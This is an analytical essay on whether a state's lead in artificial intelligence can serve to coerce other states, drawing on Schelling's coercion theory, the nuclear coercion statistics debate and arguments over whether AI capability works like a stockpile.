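# AI Capability as an Instrument of Coercion Between States

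## What it takes to coerce another state

A few states, above all the United States and China, lead in advanced artificial intelligence (AI), and analysts disagree about whether a leader can use that position to make other states comply with its threats. Those who think it can often compare AI with nuclear weapons, which states have also tried to use for coercion. Sceptics answer that AI capability develops too continuously, spreads too widely and takes too long to put to use for any state to coerce another with it.

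The dispute is partly about what counts as coercion. The standard account comes from *Arms and Influence* (1966) by Thomas Schelling, an American economist who worked on nuclear strategy. Schelling argues in the first chapter, *The Diplomacy of Violence*, that force can seize, hold or block something directly, and that it can also hurt people. Hurting people gains nothing by itself and is useful only if someone changes course to avoid it, so the victim must expect the harm and be able to escape it by giving way. Coercion in this sense means getting another state to act, or not to act, by threatening harm that it can avoid by complying.

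### Coercion and its neighbours

Schelling distinguishes coercion from brute force, which achieves a goal directly by pitting strength against strength and needs no decision from the opponent. Coercion works on the opponent's wants and fears but leaves the decision with the opponent. Wrecking a rival's data centre to stop it from training an AI model is brute force, while threatening to wreck it unless the training stops is attempted coercion, and the rival may refuse. Brute force is also more limited, because it can achieve only what requires no collaboration. In Schelling's example, an officer making an arrest can knock a man out, but to make him walk to jail, the officer needs a hold that hurts when he resists and eases when he cooperates.

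Persuasion, in the ordinary sense, means changing a government's mind on the merits, with no penalty for refusal. An inducement offers a benefit for agreeing. *The Art of Coercion* (Pauly, 2025), a study of attempts to stop states from acquiring nuclear weapons, distinguishes inducements from the promise to lift or withhold a punishment, which is part of the threat itself. Whether an offer is an inducement or part of a threat depends on the target's starting position. Offering a foreign ministry its first access to an AI model in return for a vote at the United Nations would be an inducement, but threatening to switch off a model it already relies on would be coercive.

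Recent writing on AI sometimes uses "coercion" more loosely. Just Security's *Combatting AI Coercion and the Unexpected Climate Dividend*, an article on the risks of relying on foreign computing, defines AI coercion as the use or withholding of AI systems, networks and hardware to influence another nation. That definition would include a ban on chip exports meant only to slow a rival down, even though such a ban makes no demand and the rival can do nothing to lift it. By Schelling's test, the ban is closer to brute force, and he lists denying access among the things a country can do forcibly. Such a ban may work very well, but its success would not show that anyone can coerce with chips.

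Superior power does not guarantee successful coercion either. Biddle (2020), in *Coercion Theory*, an introduction for military officers and officials, argues that the will to gain or keep what is at stake usually decides the outcome more than raw power does. Her example is Vietnam, where the United States tried to coerce the North in the 1960s but was itself coerced once the North had made victory require more sacrifice than Americans would accept. Statistics also suggest that power is often not enough. Pauly collects figures showing that American threats have succeeded 18, 29 or 31 percent of the time, depending on how one counts, and that stronger states have achieved their aims in 36 percent of their attempts to change a weaker state's behaviour. Biddle cites a review of five studies by the political scientist Alexander Downes that found a success rate of about 35 percent.

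These rates probably understate what power can do. They cover only actual threats, often against governments that had already resisted milder pressure, and leave out states that avoided provoking a threat because they knew the consequences. Even so, a state with a large lead over its target should expect most of its open demands for change to fail.

### Deterrence, compellence, punishment and denial

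Coercion comes in two forms. Deterrence aims to prevent an action that the target has not yet taken. Compellence, a word Schelling coined, aims to make the target start, stop or undo something. In "The Art of Commitment," the second chapter of *Arms and Influence*, Schelling traces the difference to timing and to who has to move first. A state that deters sets up its threat and waits, leaving the next move to the opponent. A state that compels usually has to start doing something unpleasant and keep it up until the opponent gives way, so it must also be able to bear the pressure itself for as long as that takes.

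Compellence brings further difficulties. It needs a deadline, since without one the target can put off complying indefinitely, but too short a deadline makes compliance impossible. The coercing state must also specify how far the target has to retreat, a question that doesn't arise when the demand is to do nothing. And the retreat is visible, whereas a government that yields to deterrence can always claim that it never meant to act. Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, a study of automated nuclear threats, give this visibility as the reason scholars generally regard compellence as harder than deterrence.

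The Cuban missile crisis of 1962 involved both forms of coercion. The United States had warned the Soviet Union against placing missiles in Cuba. When that deterrent threat failed, President Kennedy had to compel the Soviets to remove the missiles. In Schelling's reading, the naval blockade worked because it recovered some of the advantages of deterrence. Once American ships were in position, the Soviet government had to choose whether its freighters would sail on into a confrontation or turn back.

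A less famous case is closer to the threats that a leader in AI might make. In June 1945 French troops under Charles de Gaulle occupied the Aosta Valley in northern Italy against the wishes of their allies. Expelling them by force would have split the alliance, and argument had failed. President Truman told de Gaulle that the French army would get no more American supplies until it left, and the troops withdrew. Schelling notes that the French depended absolutely on those supplies, and that cutting them off was not the kind of act that provokes a fight. He says that blockades do little on the first day and not much more on the second, so the coercer can start one without much risk, but the target also has time to look for a way around it. France in 1945 had no other source of supplies.

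Demands about AI itself would mostly be compellent. Schelling points out that a threat meant to end something already in progress has much of the character of compellence, and AI development is already in progress in many countries. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, similarly argues that a state may be able to deter particular military uses of AI but would struggle to deter a rival from developing a more powerful future system, because nobody can say in advance what that system would look like or which signs would show that the rival was close to it. A coercer would therefore have trouble specifying what the rival must not do.

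A state can also threaten either punishment, which means making the target suffer if it defies, for instance through air strikes, a blockade or sanctions, or denial, which means making the target's action fail. NATO relied on both during the Cold War, when it wanted the Soviet Union to believe that it would repel an invasion of Western Europe and, if it could not, would retaliate with nuclear weapons. Scholars disagree about which works better. Robert Pape argues, according to Sullivan's *Mechanism for Strategic Coercion*, that punishment is generally ineffective in conventional conflicts and that the coercer has to take away the target's chance of getting what it wants. If Pape is right, AI that makes a defence much harder to break would be more useful to a coercer than AI that makes attacks more painful.

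### What a threat needs

For either form to work, the target must know what the coercer wants, care about the harm, and believe both that defiance will cause it and that compliance will prevent it. Lonergan draws much the same list from Schelling and adds that these conditions can conflict.

A clear demand can be hard to formulate. When the United States bombed North Vietnam in 1965 to make it restrain the insurgents in the South, Schelling suspected that neither government knew exactly how much control the North had over them, or which kinds of help mattered most. If a coercer demands a result rather than specific actions, the two sides can argue endlessly about whether the target has complied. The harm also has to fall on something the target values, so the coercer has to know what that is. Schelling gives the example of drivers who threaten a collision to get their way in traffic, a threat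 that doesn't work against an empty car.

Credibility is the target's belief that the coercer will carry out the threat if the target defies it. Some threats are credible from the start, since few people doubt that a country will defend its own soil. A threat to run large risks over another country's territory has to be made credible, and Schelling's best-known advice is to remove one's own option of backing down, as an army does when it burns the bridge behind it. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, it can be enough for the target to see an unacceptably high risk of punishment, even if punishment isn't certain.

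Assurance is the target's belief that the coercer will not carry out the threat if the target complies. Schelling treated it as half of every threat. "One more step and I shoot" gives a man a choice only if he believes he will be safe when he stops. In *Why US Power Does Not Deter Challenges*, Monteiro says targets must believe they will be punished if and only if they defy the coercer.

Iraq in the 1990s shows what happens without that belief. Under pressure after the Gulf War, according to Pauly, Iraq destroyed its programme for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and let inspectors in, though it never fully disclosed its past activities. Its leaders later concluded that no amount of compliance would end the sanctions. Saddam Hussein told his advisers that they could have sanctions with inspectors or sanctions without them, and he chose defiance. The evidence is unusually direct because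 American forces captured recordings of the meetings in 2003. Pauly attributes such failures to what he calls the assurance dilemma, in which steps that make a threat more believable, such as massing troops or passing sanctions laws, tend to make the promise of relief less believable. The target may also face several coercers, or several demands backed by the same punishment, so giving way to one coercer or on one demand may bring no relief.

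Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, in *Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (2021), reason that a stronger challenger is more likely to carry out its threat and, for the same reason, more likely to make new demands after the first succeeds. They tested this in March 2018 on a representative sample of 1,028 Americans, who read about an imaginary crisis in 2025. In the scenario, China demanded that the United States recognise its claim to the Diaoyu Islands, which Japan administers and calls the Senkakus. The researchers randomly varied which side was militarily stronger in the region, and whether China had kept an earlier (also imaginary) island deal with Vietnam or had pressed Vietnam for more. When China was stronger, respondents found its threats more believable and its assurances less so. A record of keeping the deal made the assurances more believable, and respondents were more willing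 to accept China's demand when both threat and assurance were credible. Ordinary citizens' responses to a short scenario are weak evidence of how a cabinet would act in a crisis. The researchers expect the effects to run in the same direction for leaders, though perhaps not to be the same size.

### The condition as a formula

Pauly draws coercion as a short decision tree. The coercer makes a threat, the target defies or concedes, and after either choice the coercer can still punish or hold back. The target's reasoning reduces to a line of algebra. Let c be what complying would cost the target and h the harm in the threat. Let p be the chance, as the target sees it, of suffering that harm after defiance, and q the chance of suffering it after compliance. Defiance then has an expected cost of p·h, and compliance an expected cost of c + q·h. The target complies when compliance is the cheaper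 of the two, which is to say when

c < (p − q)·h

A credible threat means a high p, and a strong assurance means a low q. When both are perfect (p = 1, q = 0), the condition becomes c < h. This is the test Schelling put in words, that coercion is possible when doing what the coercer wants would hurt the target less than the pain the coercer can cause.

Suppose that h is 100, in whatever units the target uses to weigh its losses, p is 0.6 and q is 0.1. The right-hand side is 0.5 × 100 = 50, so the target will meet any demand that means a loss of less than 50. If q rises to 0.5 and nothing else changes, the right-hand side falls to 0.1 × 100 = 10. A demand that means a loss of 30 would succeed in the first case but fail in the second, even though the threat is just as severe and believable, because complying now barely reduces the target's risk of harm.

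A coercer in that position could threaten more severe harm. With q still at 0.5, the harm would have to be 500 to bring the threshold back to 50, which fits Pauly's observation that targets accept a bigger risk of betrayal when the punishment is worse. Making the threat more believable may not help. If the coercer's preparations raise p from 0.6 to 0.9 but also raise q from 0.1 to 0.5, the threshold drops from 50 to 40, and the coercer is slightly worse off because of the assurance dilemma.

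The formula is a simplification. It treats a state as one calculating person, as Pape's theory also does, whereas Schelling stressed that coercing a government may require a shift of power between its factions. It leaves out reputation, although a weak state may fight a losing battle to discourage the next demand. It also holds c fixed, although a public threat can make compliance more damaging. Schelling recalls that Secretary of State Dulles saw no vital American interest in Quemoy, a small island off the Chinese coast that Taiwan held, yet thought it unacceptable for the United States to leave it under duress. The formula is most useful for finding the weak point of a threat, and is no good for predicting what a particular government will do, since nobody can measure the four quantities with any precision.

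### What "AI capability" refers to

What a coercer has is harder to define when the threat rests on AI than when it rests on nuclear weapons. Lonergan follows the political scientist Michael Horowitz in calling AI a general-purpose technology, closer to electricity than to a weapon, and divides it into data, computing power, and the algorithms that engineers build and refine. Just Security counts electricity separately, since chips are useless without it. When analyzing coercion, it helps to distinguish four things people may mean when they say a state has AI capability.

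Model weights are the numbers that training produces and that determine how a model responds to its input. They are stored in a large computer file, which a company can keep to itself while selling access over the internet, or publish as an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Compute means the chips and data centres that train and run models. These are physical goods that are made in factories, have owners and take time to deliver. Skilled people design the models, keep the data centres working and adapt the technology to particular jobs, and they can change employers or countries. Systems in use are the models at work inside banks, power grids, ministries and armed forces, together with the software and routines that have developed around them.

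A lead in one of these does not guarantee a lead in the others, and they do not all give a state the same leverage over another. A government can stop the next shipment of chips far more easily than it can recall a file that thousands of people have already copied. A large part of the dispute is whether such things add up to a stock that a state can hold back or release, or only to a continuing process.

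A state with a lead in AI could try to use it against others in four ways. It could threaten to order its companies to shut foreign users out of their most capable models. It could threaten to withhold the chips other states need to train and run models at home. It could threaten direct harm through cyberattacks or military operations that AI makes faster, cheaper or harder to stop. Or it could try to build a lead so large that rivals would have to accept its terms on every question that mattered to it.

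## How well nuclear weapons work as threats

People usually compare a coercive lead in AI to the atomic bomb. A bomb is discrete, meaning it is a separate object that its owner either uses or holds back, and much of the argument about AI is over whether a threat needs such an object. Six properties make nuclear weapons the standard comparison. Each affects whether a threat meets the compliance condition, c < (p − q)·h, where c is what the target loses by complying, h is the threatened harm, and p and q are the probabilities of that harm after defiance and after compliance.

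### Six properties of the bomb

Nuclear weapons come in separate units, so a government can load some onto bombers, move others towards a border and leave the rest in storage, all in view of the target. During the Cuban missile crisis the United States went to DEFCON-2, its second-highest alert level, which could raise p without an explicit nuclear threat. Separate units also keep q low in the short term, because a government holds back simply by not launching, and everyone can tell whether it has launched. They provide less assurance in the longer term, because the unused weapons remain available for the next dispute.

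There is also a threshold at having a bomb, even if some states stop just short of it with the material and knowledge to build one. Crossing it raises h from the level of conventional bombing to the sudden loss of whole cities. It also affects p, because a target without nuclear weapons can't retaliate with them, which gives the coercer one less reason to back down.

The bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do. A target may doubt whether a nuclear state will carry out its threat, but it doesn't doubt the weapon's effect, as it might doubt that of a weapon nobody had tried.

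Nuclear threats keep their force because the materials for a bomb are scarce. In *AI and the A-bomb* (2024), Klyman and Piliero point out that a bomb needs enriched uranium or plutonium extracted from spent fuel, that few states can produce either on an industrial scale, and that other governments can fairly easily notice reactors, centrifuges and scientists crossing borders. A threatened state therefore can't quickly build a bomb, or buy one from a neighbour without someone finding out.

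State ownership of nuclear weapons affects both p and q. The government that makes the threat also controls the weapon, so it doesn't have to persuade a company to act against its customers, and no one else can break its promise to hold back.

The last property, separability from civilian life, lowers c when the demand concerns the technology itself. A country can run power reactors without enriching uranium to bomb grade or reprocessing fuel, so it can give up the route to a bomb and keep its electricity. Klyman and Piliero note that the United States has agreements with nearly 50 countries based on that distinction. The coercer benefits too, because it can leave its own weapons unused for decades without harming its economy. Whether AI has any of these properties is a separate question from whether they are enough to make a threat work.

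### A threat that costs the coercer dearly

*Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail* (Sechser and Fuhrmann, 2013) argues that nuclear weapons are not enough for compellence, because they are poor tools of conquest and using them as punishment would have serious consequences for the coercer. It uses the example of Kashmir, which Pakistan has long wanted from India. Bombing Indian forces there would kill people whom Pakistanis regard as kin and leave parts of the land uninhabitable, so Pakistan would have to threaten New Delhi instead. Carrying out that threat could bring sanctions, isolation, new nuclear programmes among Pakistan's neighbours and even military intervention. Compellence also usually seeks something that the coercer has so far lived without, and the target can reason that nobody would accept such consequences to get it. On this account, p stays low however large h is.

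The problem is worse when the target or its protector can retaliate. Schwartz and Horowitz recount that Charles de Gaulle doubted the United States would sacrifice New York to defend Paris. Yet a threat to defend an ally is easier to believe than a threat that backs a demand for someone else's territory.

Schelling answered the credibility problem by pointing out that a low p can still be enough. He imagined two mountaineers roped together. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but one can move closer to the edge, where a slip would kill both, until the other gives in. Governments practise this tactic, called brinkmanship, by alerting their forces, delegating launch authority to commanders or, in principle, automating the launch. The compliance condition shows why it might work. If the target would lose 30 by complying and 10,000 in a nuclear war, defiance has to raise the chance of war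 by only 0.3 percentage points before complying becomes the better choice. But the side making the threat runs the same risk, so the outcome depends on which side will tolerate more of it.

Matthew Kroenig, another American political scientist, builds on this idea in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve* (2013). He argues that the state with the larger arsenal can expect to suffer less in a nuclear war and can therefore run a higher risk of one, even when both sides could retaliate after a first strike. If he is right, the number of nuclear weapons a state has matters, as well as whether it has any.

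### The statistical dispute

Sechser and Fuhrmann tested their argument on Sechser's Militarized Compellent Threats dataset, which covers 210 demands, made between 1918 and 2001, that a target change the status quo or face military force. They report that nuclear-armed states succeeded in 20 percent of their attempts and other states in more than 30 percent. They claim that the bomb brings no measurable advantage, not that it is a handicap, and they say this holds after they allow for the possibility that nuclear states choose harder disputes.

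Kroenig used an older dataset, International Crisis Behavior, and looked only at crises in which both sides had nuclear weapons. He divided these 20 crises into 52 observations, each of one state facing one opponent. In *Debating the Benefits of Nuclear Superiority for Crisis Bargaining, Part IV* (2013), he reports that the side with more weapons succeeded 53 percent of the time and the side with fewer succeeded 15 percent of the time.

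The two camps argued over these numbers online in 2013. Sechser and Fuhrmann counted whole crises and found that the superior side had won 10 of the 20, which they likened to a coin toss. That comparison isn't quite fair, because many crises end with neither side getting what it wanted. The proper benchmark is how often the inferior side won. Counting by crisis, Kroenig finds that superior states won 55 percent of the time and inferior ones 20 percent. His 55 percent is 11 of the 20 crises. The additional win is evidently the Sino-Soviet border war of 1969, which the dataset's creators recorded as a stalemate and he recoded as a Soviet victory.

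A gap of 11 to 4 is suggestive, but it comes from few events. Higgins et al., in *Survivability Not Superiority*, reanalysed Kroenig's data and found that his result depended heavily on how he coded the variables and which statistical model he chose. They also found that he had substantially understated the uncertainty, and they did not find sufficient evidence that superiority is associated with better outcomes.

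The other dataset also has problems. Kroenig (2013) objected that almost nothing in it predicts success. Neither the balance of conventional forces nor the stakes do, and the only consistent predictor in the main published table is whether the coercer made a show of force. Some results in the online appendix even suggest that weaker states compel better than stronger ones, which he took as a sign of faulty coding. Sechser and Fuhrmann answered that weak states have reasons to resist powerful ones, such as building a reputation. This may explain why strong coercers often fail, but, as Kroenig replied, powerful states also have reputations to protect.

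### Why overlapping history gives different results

Researchers disagree partly because they are asking different questions. Sechser and Fuhrmann ask whether a state with nuclear weapons gets more of its demands met than a state without them. Kroenig asks whether the state with more weapons is more likely to reach its goals when both opponents are nuclear-armed. Nuclear weapons could fail to help on average, while a larger arsenal could still give a state an advantage in the few crises where both sides have them.

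Kroenig also defines success differently from Sechser and Fuhrmann. He includes any crisis in which a state achieved its basic goals, even if the goal was to preserve the status quo. In 1995–96 China held military exercises to discourage Taiwan from moving towards independence, and the United States sent an aircraft carrier and other ships. Kroenig codes this as an American victory, but Sechser and Fuhrmann point out that China gave nothing up, so at most the Americans deterred an attack. Kroenig replies that it is often impossible to separate compellence from deterrence. The Cuban missile crisis, for example, was compellence if the status quo is the situation the day after the missiles arrived, but deterrence if it is the situation the day before. That is a good reason to study both kinds of threat, but a finding that combines them can't show that superiority helps with compellence.

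Researchers can classify even a single crisis differently. In November 1956 the Soviet premier, Nikolai Bulganin, wrote to Britain and France hinting at rocket attacks if they did not leave the Suez Canal region, and they left. Sechser's dataset lists Suez as a successful threat, while the data Kroenig used list it as a win for both the Soviet Union and the United States. But President Eisenhower was also pressing Britain and France to withdraw, and Downes and Glaser (2024), in *Compelling with the Bomb*, judge that the two countries very likely complied for reasons other than the Soviet letters.

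A deeper problem, according to Downes and Glaser, is that most of the cases contain no nuclear threat. They define a nuclear compellent threat as a demand for a change in the status quo, backed by an explicit or tacit threat to use a nuclear weapon. Only six of the 50 demands by nuclear-armed states in Sechser's data meet this definition. The share is also low in Kroenig's study and in one by Kyle Beardsley and Victor Asal. Beardsley and Asal found that a nuclear monopoly helps a state prevail in crises, but that the advantage shrinks or disappears when both sides have nuclear weapons.

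| Study | What it counts | Size | Result | Share with a nuclear compellent threat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sechser and Fuhrmann | Military threats demanding change, 1918–2001 | 210, of which 50 by nuclear states | 20% success for nuclear states, over 30% for others | 12% of the 50 |
| Kroenig | States in crises with nuclear weapons on both sides | 52 pairings in 20 crises | 53% success with more weapons, 15% with fewer | 17% |
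| Beardsley and Asal | States in crises with at least one nuclear power | 79 pairings in 36 crises | Monopoly helps, but less or not at all if both are armed | 6% |
| Downes and Glaser | Nuclear compellent threats since 1945 | 10 threats in 9 cases | 30% success | 100% |

Kroenig would not accept the last column as a criticism, because he thinks nuclear weapons affect every crisis between states that have them, even when nobody mentions them. He reasons that governments consider all of an opponent's capabilities. If so, there should still be some evidence that each side considered the arsenal, but Downes and Glaser report that in the vast majority of these cases the arsenal was irrelevant to the course of the crisis.

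The three cases they count as successes are the American threat to Japan in 1945, the American threat over Cuba in 1962 and the second of two Soviet threats to China in 1969. None is a clear-cut success. They don't claim that the bomb was the only reason for compliance in any of them, and over Cuba both sides gained something. In 1969 the Soviet Union asked other governments how they would react to a strike on China's nuclear facilities, and China returned to talks about the border. Agreeing to talk is a small concession, so c was low. With only three successes in ten attempts, the underlying success rate is also very uncertain. If the ten were a random sample, which they are not, the usual 95 percent interval would run from about 11 to 60 percent.

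Downes and Glaser explain why the size of an arsenal predicts so little. A government usually knows roughly what its opponent has before a dispute begins. Governments that care little or expect to lose stay out or give way early, so those that remain as the crisis escalates tend to be evenly matched in strength and determination. The result then depends on what each side learns about the other during the crisis. Arsenals should matter more when the nuclear threat comes as a surprise, because the target could not take it into account beforehand. The journal version, *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*, keeps this distinction. The distinction fits the broader point in *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) that such crises follow different logics, so findings shift with the choice of cases and methods.

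### The American monopoly, 1945–1949

Between July 1945 and August 1949 the United States was the only state that had tested a nuclear weapon. If owning a discrete and terrible weapon were enough for compellence, the Soviet Union should have made large concessions in those years.

The United States made substantial demands. At the foreign ministers' conference in London in September 1945, Secretary of State James Byrnes pressed for more representative governments in Romania and Bulgaria. He had hoped the bomb would make the Soviets easier to deal with, but the conference ended without agreement. At a second meeting that December, the Soviets agreed only to admit a few opposition ministers, which left communist control intact. In June 1946 the United States proposed the Baruch Plan, under which an international authority would control dangerous nuclear work everywhere and no country could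 veto the punishment of violators. The United States would give up its bombs only once the controls were in place, and the Soviet Union rejected the plan.

The closest thing to a large concession came in Iran, where Soviet troops stayed past a treaty deadline in March 1946 and then left by May. President Truman later said he had sent Stalin an ultimatum, but historians have found no record of one. Iran had also promised the Soviets an oil concession and complained to the United Nations about the troops.

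The American nuclear monopoly didn't prevent Soviet pressure either. In June 1948 the Soviet Union blocked the land routes to the western sectors of Berlin. The United States sent B-29 bombers to Britain. B-29s had dropped the atomic bombs on Japan, but these had not been adapted to carry atomic weapons. Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949, after an airlift had shown that the blockade would not starve the city. Downes and Glaser classify the American nuclear signal as deterrence, and their list of ten compellent threats includes none by the United States against the Soviet Union during the monopoly.

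So there were threats the United States could have made during its monopoly but didn't, and each term in the compliance condition suggests why. The threatened harm was smaller than it looks today. The United States had about nine bombs in mid-1946 and about fifty in mid-1948, and the Soviet Union had just survived a war that killed some 27 million of its people. The chance of punishment was low, since few could imagine Truman destroying Soviet cities over who governed Romania, particularly while the Red Army could overrun Western Europe in reply. Stalin would have given up a lot by complying, because he regarded Eastern Europe as a barrier against another invasion, and the Baruch Plan would have stopped his bomb programme while America still held its weapons. He also had little assurance that giving way once would end the demands, which is a common problem when the challenger is stronger.

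The American monopoly was also a weaker threat because it was temporary. Stalin told a journalist in September 1946 that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves, and that the monopoly could not last long. He had already ordered an all-out effort to build a Soviet bomb. His spies had also told him about the American programme before Hiroshima, so by Downes and Glaser's reasoning he could take the bomb into account before he entered each dispute.

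Japan makes the contrast clearer because it faced the same American nuclear monopoly. The United States was already at war with Japan and had already destroyed a city when Truman threatened further atomic attacks, so p was close to 1. Japan surrendered within days. The Soviet Union declared war on Japan in the same week, and historians still argue over whether the bomb or the declaration mattered more. But the bomb was most persuasive when the United States had shown that it would use it, and the United States could not recreate that condition in a quarrel over Romania.

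### The standard for comparison

The evidence for deterrence is better, though not beyond dispute. Schwartz and Horowitz say nuclear weapons appear to deter major nuclear attacks on a country's homeland, and even sceptics such as Sechser and Fuhrmann accept that they may have value as deterrents. Nobody can prove why an attack did not happen. But the logic is stronger, since p is high when a state is defending its own survival, and the target usually gives up little by leaving it alone. The weapon's discreteness helps, because the owner can keep it ready for years and the target can avoid the threatened strike by staying put.

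Ruiz and Preble (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter*, accuse advocates of larger arsenals of treating weapons built to prevent catastrophe as tools for extracting concessions. A deterrent can still help a state gain territory. *The Limited Power of Nuclear Threats*, the Arms Control Association's review of Sechser and Fuhrmann's later book, describes how a nuclear state might seize land by conventional force, as Russia did in Ukraine, while its arsenal discourages resistance. This combines brute force with deterrence, and neither requires the victim to hand anything over.

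Discreteness therefore helps deterrence more clearly than it helps compellence. A common argument about AI is that nuclear weapons coerce because they are discrete, and that AI cannot coerce because it is not. The premise about nuclear weapons is weak for compellence. Nuclear-armed states succeeded in a fifth of their demands, and states that relied only on armies, navies and other forces with no sharp threshold did at least as well. An AI threat would not have to work very often to match nuclear weapons at compellence, although the nuclear record is no evidence that it would manage even that, and matching them at deterrence would be much harder.

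## Is AI capability a stock or a process?

A nuclear arsenal is a stock, meaning a capability that exists in separate, countable units which its owner can hold back or release at will. Sceptics of AI coercion see AI as a process, which exists only as continuing development and use and so has no unit to hold back. Set out as premises and a conclusion, their argument runs:

1. AI is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon.
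2. Its value to a state rises by degrees, with nothing like the step from no bomb to one bomb.
3. It has no unit that a state can count or display.
4. Companies develop it anyway, for commercial reasons, whatever other states do.
5. Therefore a state cannot make its AI capability conditional on another state's conduct, which is what coercion requires.

The premises come from writers addressing other questions. Paul Scharre, an American defence analyst, sought to refute claims of an arms race in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). Horowitz and Kahn (2025) opposed plans to regulate AI on the nuclear model in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, an essay for the online magazine AI Frontiers. In November 2025, Lonergan examined AI and deterrence. In *The Path of Most Resistance*, Dumbacher (2025) asked how far arms control could apply to artificial general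 intelligence, a term for AI that could match people at most mental work.

These writers all treat AI as something other than a weapon. The claim about gradual value comes from Horowitz and Kahn, and most of the claim about counting comes from Scharre and Dumbacher. Scharre, Lonergan, and Horowitz and Kahn all stress the role of private companies. The conclusion goes further than these writers do. Lonergan, for instance, thinks that building AI into weapons could make some threats more credible.

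### Electricity is general-purpose too

Like Lonergan, Scharre compares AI to electricity, and also to the internal combustion engine and computer networks. In their chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe agree that AI is "not a discrete weapon system" but an innovation that improves whatever people add it to.

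The comparison is a good one, but a supplier can cut off electricity. In an example from Just Security, Singapore imports hydropower from Laos through Thailand and Malaysia, so any of those three governments could in principle interrupt the supply. Singapore would have something to lose if one of them threatened to do so, even though the power line isn't a weapon and there is no stockpile of electricity to count. By contrast, a country may have to buy solar panels from China, but once installed they produce power for 25 to 30 years without anyone's further permission.

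A supplier has leverage when the user needs the supply to continue. A general-purpose technology can reach its users either as a continuing supply or as something they keep. Using a foreign AI model over the internet is like importing electricity, while running an open-weight model that one has already downloaded is like owning a solar panel.

Generality can also raise either c or h in the compliance condition, c < (p − q)·h. If the coercer demands that the target give up AI, generality raises c, because the target would lose AI in its hospitals and factories as well as in its military. AI has no equivalent of the sharp line between civil and military nuclear programmes, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), so the target could not keep a harmless civilian version. If the coercer instead threatens to withhold AI from a state that already relies on it, generality raises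 h, because the loss would affect more of the economy.

General-purpose technologies can also change which states can coerce others. Scharre writes that in 1790 Europe and India each had about a quarter of the world's manufacturing output and China about a third. By 1900 Europe had 62 percent, China 6 percent and India less than 2 percent, and by 1914 Europeans occupied or controlled more than 80 percent of the world's land. OpenAI, which has a commercial interest in the idea, argues in a paper on international security that such technologies have often shaped the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

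But Europeans built their empires with the ships, guns and money that industry gave them, not by threatening to withhold steam engines. Dumbacher similarly argues that AI has a military effect only once someone connects it to hardware or infrastructure. A government that threatens a strike with AI-guided missiles is coercing with the missiles, which it can count, parade and hold back like any others.

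### Gradual progress and sudden effects

According to Horowitz and Kahn, a state either has nuclear weapons or does not, and even the oldest and crudest bomb has enormous consequences for international politics. An old machine gun or aircraft carrier has no such effect. They group AI with guns and carriers because its usefulness depends on how well it performs.

That is a fair description of AI so far, but it doesn't rule out coercion. The compliance condition doesn't require h to jump. Armies and navies also improve gradually, and states have coerced others with both. Gradual value matters more for the size of h, because a state that loses the best model can use the next best and lose only the difference between them.

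In June 2026, the US government ordered the American company Anthropic to cut foreign nationals off from two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, after learning of a way around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic replied in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could already do what the government had seen. Anthropic was defending its product, but if it was right, a foreign user could have found that particular ability elsewhere.

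Gradual improvement in a model can produce a sudden change in what it can do. Suppose a task takes 50 steps, all of which must succeed, and a model has the same independent chance of getting each one right. At 95 percent per step, the model completes the task about 8 percent of the time (0.95 to the power of 50). At 99 percent, it completes the task about 61 percent of the time. If the task is breaking into a network, this modest gain in reliability per step turns an intruder that usually fails into one that usually gets in. Real models can notice and repair some mistakes, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism.

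In April 2026, Anthropic announced that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers. In *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, Dodge and Hochberg (2026) see this as a sharp change. (They disclose that Claude, an Anthropic model, largely wrote that part of their article.) The number of flaws does not show how sudden the change was unless we also know what earlier models found with the same effort.

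Horowitz and Kahn accept that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, might have a binary effect if it gave its creator a lasting lead, though they call the concept ambiguous and unproven. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, who thinks a lead of "mere months could be decisive" if AI begins to improve very rapidly. Vaynman and Volpe expect the major powers to reach each milestone soon after one another. A new ability helps a coercer only until the target can match or defend against it, so the length of the lead matters more than whether progress is smooth.

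### What a state can count and show

Scharre notes that AI systems are harder to count than ships or ballistic missiles. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* says there are many statistics about who is ahead in AI but little agreement on which of them matter. AI capability is also hard to display. Arms control has relied on visible tests, quantities or use, as Dumbacher points out, and a bystander can't see AI being used. Lonergan adds that the models are opaque and their owners have reasons for secrecy, which makes it hard for a state to reveal or brandish what it has. In an example from Dodge and Hochberg, the same model can write a legal brief, draft fraudulent emails and help to design proteins on the same day, without any change in the inventory an inspector would check.

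But some parts of AI do come in units. The owner of a weights file can lock it away, copy it, have it stolen or take it off the servers, and a state can count chips like other goods. Horowitz and Kahn themselves write that states might amass "large stockpiles" of chips.

An observer learns much less from counting model files than from counting warheads, because one file can run on ten chips or be copied to run on a million. Counting chips is more informative, since their number limits how much work a state's models can do at once, but it reveals little about how good those models are.

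Horowitz and Kahn's remaining objection is about excludability, or how well an owner can keep others from getting something. They argue that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium. People can copy software and knowledge indefinitely. Chips come closest, but smugglers have moved large numbers of them into China, and Chinese firms may in time learn to make the best ones. This objection is serious if the aim is to keep others from ever getting a technology, as in nuclear non-proliferation.

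A coercer has to control the supply only until the target gives way, which is less than non-proliferation requires. Horowitz and Kahn acknowledge that export controls provide "a window of time" before competitors catch up. A two-year window would be no use for non-proliferation but could be long enough for a threat with a three-month deadline. The length of such a window depends on how quickly AI capability spreads between states.

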